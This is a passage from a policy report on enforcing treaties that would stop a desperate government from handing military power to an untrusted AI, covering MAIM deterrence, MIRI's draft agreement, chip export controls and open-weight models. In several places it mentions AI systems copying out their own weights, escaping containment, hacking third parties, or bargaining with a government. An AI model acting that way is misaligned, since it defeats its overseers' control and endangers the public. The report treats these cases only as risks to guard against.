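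If nothing but the threat of a wider war can outweigh the prize, MAIM could still work between two secure states that both accept the danger of such a war, but it could hardly work on a state that already expects to lose one.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold examines the monitoring that deterrence requires. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no trace visible to satellites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors had used, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold adds that many laboratories work on AI at once, that AI could advance faster than spies can track it, and that a government can't easily tell whether spies are trying to monitor its project or steal it. Rivals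 could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Either mistake makes obeying worth less. Suppose the secure state scores a world where everybody holds back at 90, and defeat by a rival's hidden project at 10. If it thinks these are equally likely, its baseline is 50. If punishment is 50 per cent likely, its break-even chance falls from 82 to 33 per cent, although nobody has attacked it and the threat against it has not changed. A state that fears a mistaken attack also has less reason to obey, because obeying may not protect it.

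Inspections can therefore both catch cheats and reassure a government that its rivals have stopped too, which raises its baseline. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspections would make MAIM more stable, and think the threat of sabotage could pressure states to accept them.

### Whether rivals would act

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack clearly crosses a red line, is visible on its way and is easy to trace to its source, and both sides understand the rules. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM lacks these four features. They are unsure whether it has equivalents of the other three, which are that the victim's nuclear weapons would very probably survive an attack, that they would very probably get through, and that nuclear weapons don't launch themselves.

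They also argue that other states could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to leave an American project alone because they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

This is a serious problem for a treaty aimed at desperate governments, because the governments enforcing it will mostly be comfortable ones. An attack would put much at risk for them but little for their target, so the target may be able to frighten them more than they can frighten it.

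Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before a project succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it. They add that red lines can be vague and still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. As for speed, they say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

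The point about retaliation seems right, and it is the most useful part of the reply for dealing with an actor facing ruin. Sabotage can work even when the target isn't afraid. But it then works by denying the target a capability, so its success depends on whether saboteurs can actually disable the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be worth having even if a rival ignored it. Sabotage would slow the rival down, protecting the project would use up its money and engineers, and open defiance would show everyone else what it intended. They doubt that any state would persist "at all costs" against such a response. This is plausible for a government with something to lose, but a doomed one might persist. The escalation ladder could even help it, because the pauses that let a cautious government back down would also give a desperate one time to finish the handover. Enforcers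 could start higher up the ladder against a desperate target, but then they would be more likely to start a war over a mistake.

### RAND's alternative

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that each would watch the other so nervously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

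Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI programmes elsewhere and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make its data centres, infrastructure and society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach, relying on a more resilient AI industry to discourage attacks without slowing American progress.

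These proposals mostly improve a government's baseline. A government that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to gamble, so the proposals might prevent some of the desperation that MAIM could create. Mazarr's version depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side wins. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected such a moment might still lash out. His version also wouldn't help a government that was losing an ordinary war.

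Resilience also creates a problem for the rule in this report's opening example. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that no enemy can destroy it. If the government that owns the infrastructure later collapses and hands it to an untrusted AI, nobody else will be able to destroy it either. Air strikes can't serve as a last resort if every country's data centres are built to survive them.

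### The enforcement clauses in MIRI's draft agreement

Abecassis later co-wrote a complete alternative, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit the training of AI models, monitor large groups of chips and ban some research. The table marks the treaty's main enforcement clauses, which MIRI's *Summary* also gives in shorter form.

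| Clause | How it works | What remains if the government faces ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for people who do banned research (Article IX) | Punishment | Little, because their own government has to impose them |
| Sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans (Articles XI and XII) | Punishment | Almost nothing |
| Orders to give up AI hardware (Article XI) | Denial of capability | Only what others can take by force |
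| Sabotage, seizure or destruction of chips (Article XII) | Deterrence by denial, then denial of capability | Whatever the attackers can destroy in time |
| Removing the means to build superintelligence from a state that leaves (Article XV) | Denial of capability | A lot if the state gives notice, little if it doesn't |

Article X is not one of the enforcement articles, but it may work better than most of them against a government facing ruin. It would oblige members to offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families, along with travel documents and help leaving safely. This offer could persuade the engineers a collapsing government would need, even when no threat would sway its leaders.

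Article XII, on "Protective Actions", contains the main threat. If there is credible evidence that anybody is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, any member may act to stop it. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware.

The article also offers an assurance by barring members from using an attack as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. An attacker must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and must stop once the danger has passed. These rules limit how much harm a violator can face under the treaty, but they give a secure government a clearer reason to obey. They would not help leaders facing ruin from an enemy outside the treaty's control.

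Recent history also makes the assurance harder to believe. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for limited action, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme. Three months after the draft appeared, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and called for regime change. A government reading Article XII today may doubt that a strike on its data centre would be the last.

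In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They want military action available partly so that the treaty works even against actors who wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. This reasoning treats defiance as a mistake that better information might correct, but the doomed leaders in the earlier calculations could believe every warning about the AI and still take the deal.

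The draft would also be hard to enforce against the two countries that would run it. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which can make new decisions only if all its members agree. Either could therefore block a short-notice inspection of its own sites or a formal call for sanctions on itself. Any member may still take Protective Actions alone, and the council reviews them afterwards. So if one superpower broke the treaty, enforcement would depend on whether the other was willing to attack it, which is the same problem MAIM has.

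### What the draft would and would not forbid

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop people from building a superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The losing government in the opening example instead gives power to an AI that already exists.

Some of that deal would break the draft's rules. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to stay in a monitored facility, so the government could not legally give the AI a large data centre of its own. But it might be legal to let the AI run drones and air defences from a monitored site if the AI did not meet the definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, the rules must cover its use as well as its training, and that this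 would take more invasive controls than the ones they propose. Anyone drafting the rule discussed here would have to write those controls.

Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that time the other members may make sure that it doesn't keep the means to build a superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and has no similar clause. Article XV is a real improvement in handling a government in slow decline, which might otherwise leave legally and then do as it liked. But a government that expects to fall in three weeks won't give notice. If it expels the inspectors, the other members must fall back on Article XII.

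### A coalition against superintelligence

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published in the same month as the draft, takes a different view of deterrence. It argues that superintelligence "cannot be addressed through deterrence" because too many powerful actors may believe they can win the race. It concludes that societies that want to survive must make it impossible for anybody to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

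This is hard to reconcile with a treaty whose notes put deterrence at its core. The two are consistent if threats are meant for states that respond to them, and controls and force for everyone else. The essay gives better guidance for dealing with an actor facing ruin, but its reasoning is about people who are too hopeful about superintelligence, whereas a doomed government may see superintelligence as its only hope.

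The essay presents the coalition as a way of understanding the same draft agreement, not as a new treaty. People often compare such agreements with nuclear nonproliferation, which keeps an existing weapon from spreading. MIRI wants to prevent the technology from being created, so its restrictions apply to superpowers as well as terrorists. This avoids the main flaw in MAIM's division of labour, because a great power that later fell into ruin would already be under controls.

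MIRI compares its proposed coalition with wartime alliances between rivals. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Such alliances can justify enormous expense. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects halting the development of superintelligence to cost far less.

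The Chinese Nationalists and Communists allied against a Japanese army they could see attacking them. MIRI concedes that the danger from superintelligence may not look clear or external, but expects it to become clearer with time. It also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The Nationalists and Communists went back to fighting each other after Japan's defeat, and by 1949 the Nationalists had lost the mainland. A rule about desperate governments could fail sooner, because a member's fears may change while the threat is still there. A member of an AI coalition that was losing to another member, as the Nationalists lost to the Communists, might fear its partner more than any AI.

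Wartime coalitions also tend to seek total victory, as the Allies did when they demanded unconditional surrender. A coalition against superintelligence would instead need to aim at destroying projects and leave governments a way to survive. The limits in Article XII are meant to serve this purpose.

### What governments have agreed by December 2026

No treaty in force forbids a government from handing power to an AI it doesn't trust. The closest commitments concern nuclear weapons. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. None of these statements provides for inspections or penalties, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep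 such a commitment.

Binding rules on AI mostly leave out the military. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and relies on members reporting to one another. The European Union's AI Act does impose penalties, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies that break its rules on general-purpose models. Companies usually have plenty to lose, but the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

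At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of large technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to put controls on their most advanced models, monitor them, and bring in outside auditors to check that the models don't break into other computer systems. Their boards are supposed to oversee the work.

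Trump called the voluntary AI safety pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of consequences for companies that break it. Companies also seem free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the pact as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the pact leaves room for later federal legislation.

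The only penalty for breaking the commitment is embarrassment. That may still influence companies, because they need customers and investors. Good internal controls could also make it harder for a model to copy out its own weights, the first step in Shulman's scenario. But the commitment is between one government and six companies, and it doesn't limit what that government, or any other, may do with an AI in a war.

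Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these measures would penalise a government or deny it access to anything. Disclosure and independent checks could warn other countries earlier that a government was preparing to hand control to an AI, but those countries would still need some means of stopping it.

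## What has to be out of reach before a crisis

To hand power to an AI, the losing government in the opening example needs chips, electricity, the AI itself, and a way to connect the AI to the drones, air defences and factories it will control. If any of these is missing, the deal cannot go ahead, however little the leaders fear punishment. The table shows who could withhold each one, and until when.

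| What the government needs | Who could withhold it | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its own soil | Chip makers and the states that license exports | Delivery, unless the chips have remote locks |
| Rented chips abroad | The company or state that hosts them | Any time |
| Electricity | Almost nobody outside the country, except by attack | Any time, but only for large data centres |
| Model weights | The company that trained the model | Somebody copies or publishes them |
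| An AI that offers itself | The company running it | It gets out |
| Connections to weapons and infrastructure | The government's own engineers and officers | The forces are automated |

Outsiders have the most control over chips, because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But China is building its own supply chain, and smuggling is common. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. Chips also stay useful for a few years, so an embargo that begins with the war leaves the government with the chips it had already bought.

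Rented chips are much easier to take away than chips a country owns, because the owner of a foreign data centre only has to close the account. It is therefore safer for a country that might one day collapse to rent chips abroad than to own them. Its leaders will probably see this too, and want some chips at home.

Cutting off electricity only works against big projects. An H100-class chip uses a little over a kilowatt, including cooling, so a diesel generator can run 16 of them. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to replace if the grid fails.

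Companies can secure model weights, but nobody can recall a copy once it has got out. In Shulman's scenario, the AI makes the copy itself. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, refers to recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. Those cases fall far short of bargaining with a government, but an AI would have to escape before it could bargain. The company running the AI has the best chance of preventing an escape. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest limiting the AI's hacking skills, cutting its links to outside networks and watching it for signs of deception.

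Outsiders have the least control over connections, since the government owns its radars and its power grid. If it has already automated its air defences with software it trusts, it only needs to change which AI gives the orders. A treaty could require some steps to stay manual, but few armies would let foreign inspectors check an air defence network for compliance.

### The controls, step by step

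Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues turn a similar idea into treaty clauses with specific numbers. Both groups wrote mainly about other dangers, so treaty drafters should check whether each control would still work immediately after a desperate government expelled the inspectors.

The first step is to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues' draft would give each member 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. The register would list the chips' type, number and location, and members would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search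 to become quite difficult below 100. After an expulsion, other countries would still know from the register where most of the chips had been, but the register wouldn't stop anyone from using them.

The second step is to track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft would halt production wherever tracking was impossible, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. The whole Executive Council would have to agree to any export of chip-making machines, because a factory can supply a country with chips for many years after that country leaves the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues would license each sale, require owners to report resales, send officers to check the chips' locations against the records, and supervise the disposal of old chips. Of all the steps, this one remains the most effective after a country is expelled, because its government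 can't misuse chips it never received.

Third, inspectors would monitor what the chips are doing. The draft bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, is a good precedent. But this monitoring ends when the inspectors leave. Scher and colleagues would also allow less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites, which may be the first data centres a losing government would hand over.

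Fourth, chip makers could build limits into the chips. One limit depends on knowing where a chip is. To find out, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that several measurements could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. They also suggest chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renews their licence.

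A licence of this kind could still work after the inspectors had left, since the chips would stop when nobody renewed it. But Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, think versions able to resist a capable state are two to five years away. They hope engineers could then fit them to existing chips within another year or two, if somebody had kept track of those chips. Hendrycks and colleagues present these features as a supplement to export controls and don't expect them to be perfectly secure.

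The last step is to protect the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving access only to staff who need it, watching for disloyal insiders, testing defences with staged break-ins and sharing intelligence about hackers. They aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They think keeping out a superpower's spies is implausible, and that trying would drive away much of the foreign talent American companies depend on. But a losing great power, or a small state with a great power behind it, could get past these defences.

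### What exists in December 2026

Most of these controls are still designs. The main exception is American export licensing, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

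The rule also covers rented chips. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipments. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100s to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The same rule weakened control of model weights, at least formally, by removing their export classification. That classification was part of a January 2025 regulation that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

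Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters check where their chips end up. In November, it was one of three chip bills under discussion for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately that they could track chips. Engineers have already used H100s to demonstrate location checks based on signal delays, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

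The bill would leave gaps in a crisis. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year to start requiring the checks. Site inspections are only one of several permitted methods, and the text calls them "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them. The bill also wouldn't turn off any chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch or a location-based lock. US officials could therefore learn under the law that a collapsing government had taken chips it shouldn't have, but someone would still have to recover them physically.

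All these measures are American, and they limit what some other countries can buy. No international body registers chips, tracks them from the factory or inspects how they are used. Under newer proposals, such as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would enter laboratories and data centres, but that plan is mainly meant to catch people who train new models without permission.

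### Why limits on training do not prevent use

Training a model means working out its weights from enormous amounts of data. Running the model uses the finished weights and takes far fewer chips than training.

A thousand chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic that is about two and a half times as fast, which would cut this to 12 days. Either way, the project needs a fairly large data centre for weeks, so inspectors have some chance of noticing it.

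Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, can run on far fewer than 1,000 chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as the easiest setup. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running it on 16 older chips. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more for serving many users.

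The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, so 16 of them reach the draft's limit without exceeding it, and their owner would not have to declare them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications. They counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had received more training than the draft would allow.

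A government three weeks from defeat has no time to train a new model, but it could use an existing one. A single copy can't run a country's air defences and its factories, but 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies, at 16 chips each, as soon as somebody loaded the weights.

Some of the technical controls would still let a government take the dangerous step of putting an existing AI in charge of its army. Scher and colleagues point out that training with current methods needs much faster links between chips than running a model does. Slow cables would therefore prevent training while letting existing services continue, which is a good compromise for a treaty against building superintelligence.

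Limits on training make the AI systems available to a desperate government less capable. A weaker AI is less likely to save the leaders, so they have less reason to trust it with their army. To prevent the government from using AI this way at all, however, a rule would have to limit how many chips it holds or let somebody else turn them off.

### Combining several barriers

No single control has to be perfect if the government must get past several. Suppose export controls stop 80 per cent of attempts to get enough chips, security at the AI companies stops 80 per cent of attempts to get a suitable model, and manual controls on the weapons stop 80 per cent of attempts to connect the model to them. If the three are independent, an attempt has a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of getting past them all.

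For the losing state, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 5 per cent, so it would give up if it believed these figures. The doomed state would still try, because its threshold is only 0.5 per cent. To dissuade it, the signatories would have to either make each barrier stop about 83 per cent of attempts or add a fourth barrier as good as the existing three.

With the barriers in place, 992 in 1,000 attempts by doomed leaders would fail, however good the leaders think their chances are. But if ten doomed governments made one attempt each, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

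The barriers would probably not be independent. A powerful ally could supply chips, weights and technicians together. A skilled AI might help its partners get past every control that depends on software. War could drive out the inspectors, the foreign engineers and the more cautious officers at the same time. A government that has got past one barrier has also shown that it is unusually capable, so it will probably do better than average against the next.

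Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one such cause removes all three barriers together. The chance of success is then 10 per cent plus 0.8 per cent of the remaining 90, or about 11 per cent, which is more than enough to tempt the losing state. The shared weakness accounts for nearly all the danger, so strengthening each barrier from 80 to 90 per cent would hardly help.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend layers of defence because they expect each one to have holes. In a rule about desperate governments, the layers should have different weaknesses. Signatories could divide control of them, for example by having one country approve chip licences while companies in other countries hold the model weights. Physical barriers should back up software ones.

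### Using threats while they still work

A government close to defeat will not agree to controls that block its last way out. The same government might have agreed ten years earlier, when it had a lot to lose and no plans to empower an AI.

Suppose that accepting inspections and chip locks would lower the secure state from 90 points to 80. Other countries threaten sanctions that would take away 30 points if it refuses, and it thinks they are 50 per cent likely to impose them. Refusing would leave it with 75 points on average, so it accepts. The losing state has only 10 points. Even if the same countries threatened to take all of them, a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 points is an average loss of only 5. It would refuse any control that lowered its total by more than 5 points.

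A threat is therefore more useful for enforcing the controls than for forbidding the final act. MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM* similarly recommends drawing red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, mainly because rivals can see these more easily than progress in software. Another advantage of early red lines is that a state crossing them probably still has something to lose.

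Offers of help can also secure early agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure nuclear and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The new governments were short of money, but their leaders did not expect to be executed, so they had good reason to accept help.

Controls agreed before a crisis have to work during it without the government's consent. For chips with expiring licences, this depends on how long each licence lasts. A one-month licence is useless against a government that expects to fall in three weeks, because the chips will still work when it falls. A one-day licence would stop the chips in time, but it would also stop them whenever the licensing system broke down.

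Secure governments may also refuse to let foreigners hold an off switch for chips that their banks and hospitals use, because they could reasonably fear that somebody would use it in a trade dispute. The signatories would need to reassure them, perhaps by requiring several countries to act together and by naming the few events that would justify a shutdown. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that a country was complying. The United States and China could each veto a shutdown of its own chips.

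A more drastic option is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips under supervision so that people can still use today's AI, and accept that a state that broke the treaty could then move faster. But keeping the chips is riskier if a government could seize them and use them the same day.

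### Sabotage and air strikes

If the early controls fail, the signatories can still try to destroy what the government has. The best-known case of sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI's essay, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium.

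The same rate of damage would leave the government with 890 of its 1,000 chips. Training up to the 10²⁴ limit would take about 32 days instead of 29, and the number of copies it could run would fall from about 60 to 55. One case can't tell us how well sabotage would work against data centres, which differ from centrifuges. But MIRI's essay gives reasons to expect sabotage to slow a project rather than stop it. Developers can restart from a saved version of their model, and different operators use different hardware, so one attack is unlikely to reach all of it. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and progress slowed but never stopped.

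Bombs would do more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. A large data centre is therefore a fairly easy target for countries that have already located it and are willing to attack its owner.

Suppose the strikes destroy 95 per cent of the chips. With 50 left, training to the limit would take about 19 months, so a project to build a new model would effectively be over. The 50 chips could still run three copies of an existing model. Three copies could not take over the work of an army, and the AI would have lost the large data centre it had asked for, so the bargain would be worth much less to both sides. But they might let the AI keep operating while it looked for more chips or another partner.

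Any attack would also have to come before the AI made retaliation too dangerous, and a desperate government would have every reason to hide the deal until then.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria shows how far outsiders can disarm a government during a war. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Assad agreed.

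Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its production equipment was out of action by the end of October that year. The last of the declared chemicals left the country by ship in June 2014, and other countries destroyed most of them abroad or at sea. Inspectors and crews worked in Syria while the civil war continued.

The threat worked because Assad still had a lot to lose. He had lost control of much of the country, but Russia and Iran supported him, and American air strikes might have tipped the war against him. Giving up the weapons made his survival more likely. Although the war was already two years old, the threat came early enough to work.

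On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, which Syria and Russia denied. The investigators found chemical traces linking the sarin to an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, so Syria had either kept some of the ingredient back or made more in the same way. Its forces had also been dropping chlorine since 2014. Countries need chlorine to treat water, so nobody could have removed all of it.

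Assad was not desperate in April 2017, since his forces had retaken Aleppo four months earlier with Russian help. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how leaders facing ruin behave, but it shows that the inspectors had removed only the weapons Syria declared. The OPCW had warned for years that the declaration was incomplete. After the regime fell in December 2024, the organisation said there were more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites, several times as many as Assad had admitted. Israel bombed some suspected sites within days of his flight to Moscow to keep the weapons from whoever came next.

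Removing most of the stockpile probably still saved many lives. No later chemical attack in Syria killed as many people as the one in Ghouta, and a government with 1,300 tonnes could have launched many more attacks of that size. It is impossible to be sure, because fear of American strikes may also have held Assad back.

Chips resemble sarin in that an incomplete inspection still does a lot of good. A government that hides 50 of its 1,000 chips and loses the rest can run only a twentieth as many copies of an AI. Weights are different, because a government that keeps one copy can make as many more as its chips can run.

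## How denial leaks, and how it can create desperate actors

A government doesn't need to steal or hide a model's weights if a company has already published them. Anyone can download the weights of these *open-weight* models, and the company can't take them back. Denying weights to a government therefore works only for models better than the best published one, and only until a published model catches up.

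### How long the best models stay out of reach

The best open AI models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider for some skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide to how it would perform in a war.

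Suppose that in January a company finishes a model that could run a country's air defences, and guards the weights perfectly. If these gaps hold, a losing government could download a comparable model between May and November.

It would also need fewer chips as time went on. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. If the number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability halves every year, a government that hid 50 chips from inspectors could run three copies today, at 16 chips each, and 12 equally capable copies in two years with the same chips. A treaty could keep lowering its 16-chip limit, but Scher and colleagues expect searches to become difficult below 100 chips.

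An older model is worth less to a government whose enemies have newer ones. If both sides have automated their air defences, the side whose model is six months out of date may well lose. This makes the deal less tempting, but it is still risky for everybody else, because an AI that can't win the war might copy itself abroad or get hold of weapons.

Open models could also help attackers break other barriers, such as chip locks. Programmers often publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update, so attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Chip locks differ from browsers, but they also depend on software that needs ongoing updates.

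The clearest early warning would be a closed model passing a test of a dangerous skill, such as escaping from its servers, because an open model would probably pass the same test within a year. The signatories should use that time to strengthen barriers that don't depend on keeping AI scarce, such as manual controls on weapons.

They could also agree not to publish models above a certain level of ability, but this would hardly work unless China joined. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported in June that the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, while China was spreading open models abroad. Controlling one American company's weights achieves little if a Chinese company publishes similar ones a few months later.

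### States that make their own chips

Nobody can withhold chips from a great power that makes them or already owns them in large numbers. Such a power could let other countries monitor its data centres and share control of them, but it would have to agree to this while it was still secure.

Whether it would agree depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Two states score 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, even if inspections prove that its rival has stopped.

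Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. So do Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would bring such a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI that each state would prefer both to hold back. They call this a *trust dilemma*, in which states race only if they expect their rivals to. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the example turns it into one. A state then does better by holding back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, and inspections can give it that confidence.

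This argument for mutual monitoring works between secure states, but not for a state that is losing a war, because that state will still be defeated if both sides hold back. If that outcome is worth only 1 to it, it does better by racing, no matter how good the inspections are.

Katzke and Futerman also expect monitoring to be practical, because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian uses of AI. This may be true of building a new AI, but a government that puts an existing model in charge of its army can run it in the same data centres that already serve customers.

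A shutdown system under joint control could deal with this, if the drafter can settle who may use it. Suppose the United States and China build a system that can turn off either country's data centres. If both must agree to a shutdown, a collapsing government can veto the shutdown of its own data centres. If either can act alone, it could use the system to attack the other's banks and hospitals. Letting several other countries decide would be better, but a great power might not trust them.

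A great power could also make chips without the locks, so inspectors would have to watch its factories as well as its data centres. Early signs of trouble would include a new factory that inspectors can't enter, or a growing list of sites that the government calls military. Other countries can do little short of war once a great power has expelled the inspectors, so they should try hard to keep it from facing ruin.

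### Japan's decision in 1941

Denial can also make a government desperate. Japan attacked the United States little more than four months after losing access to American oil.

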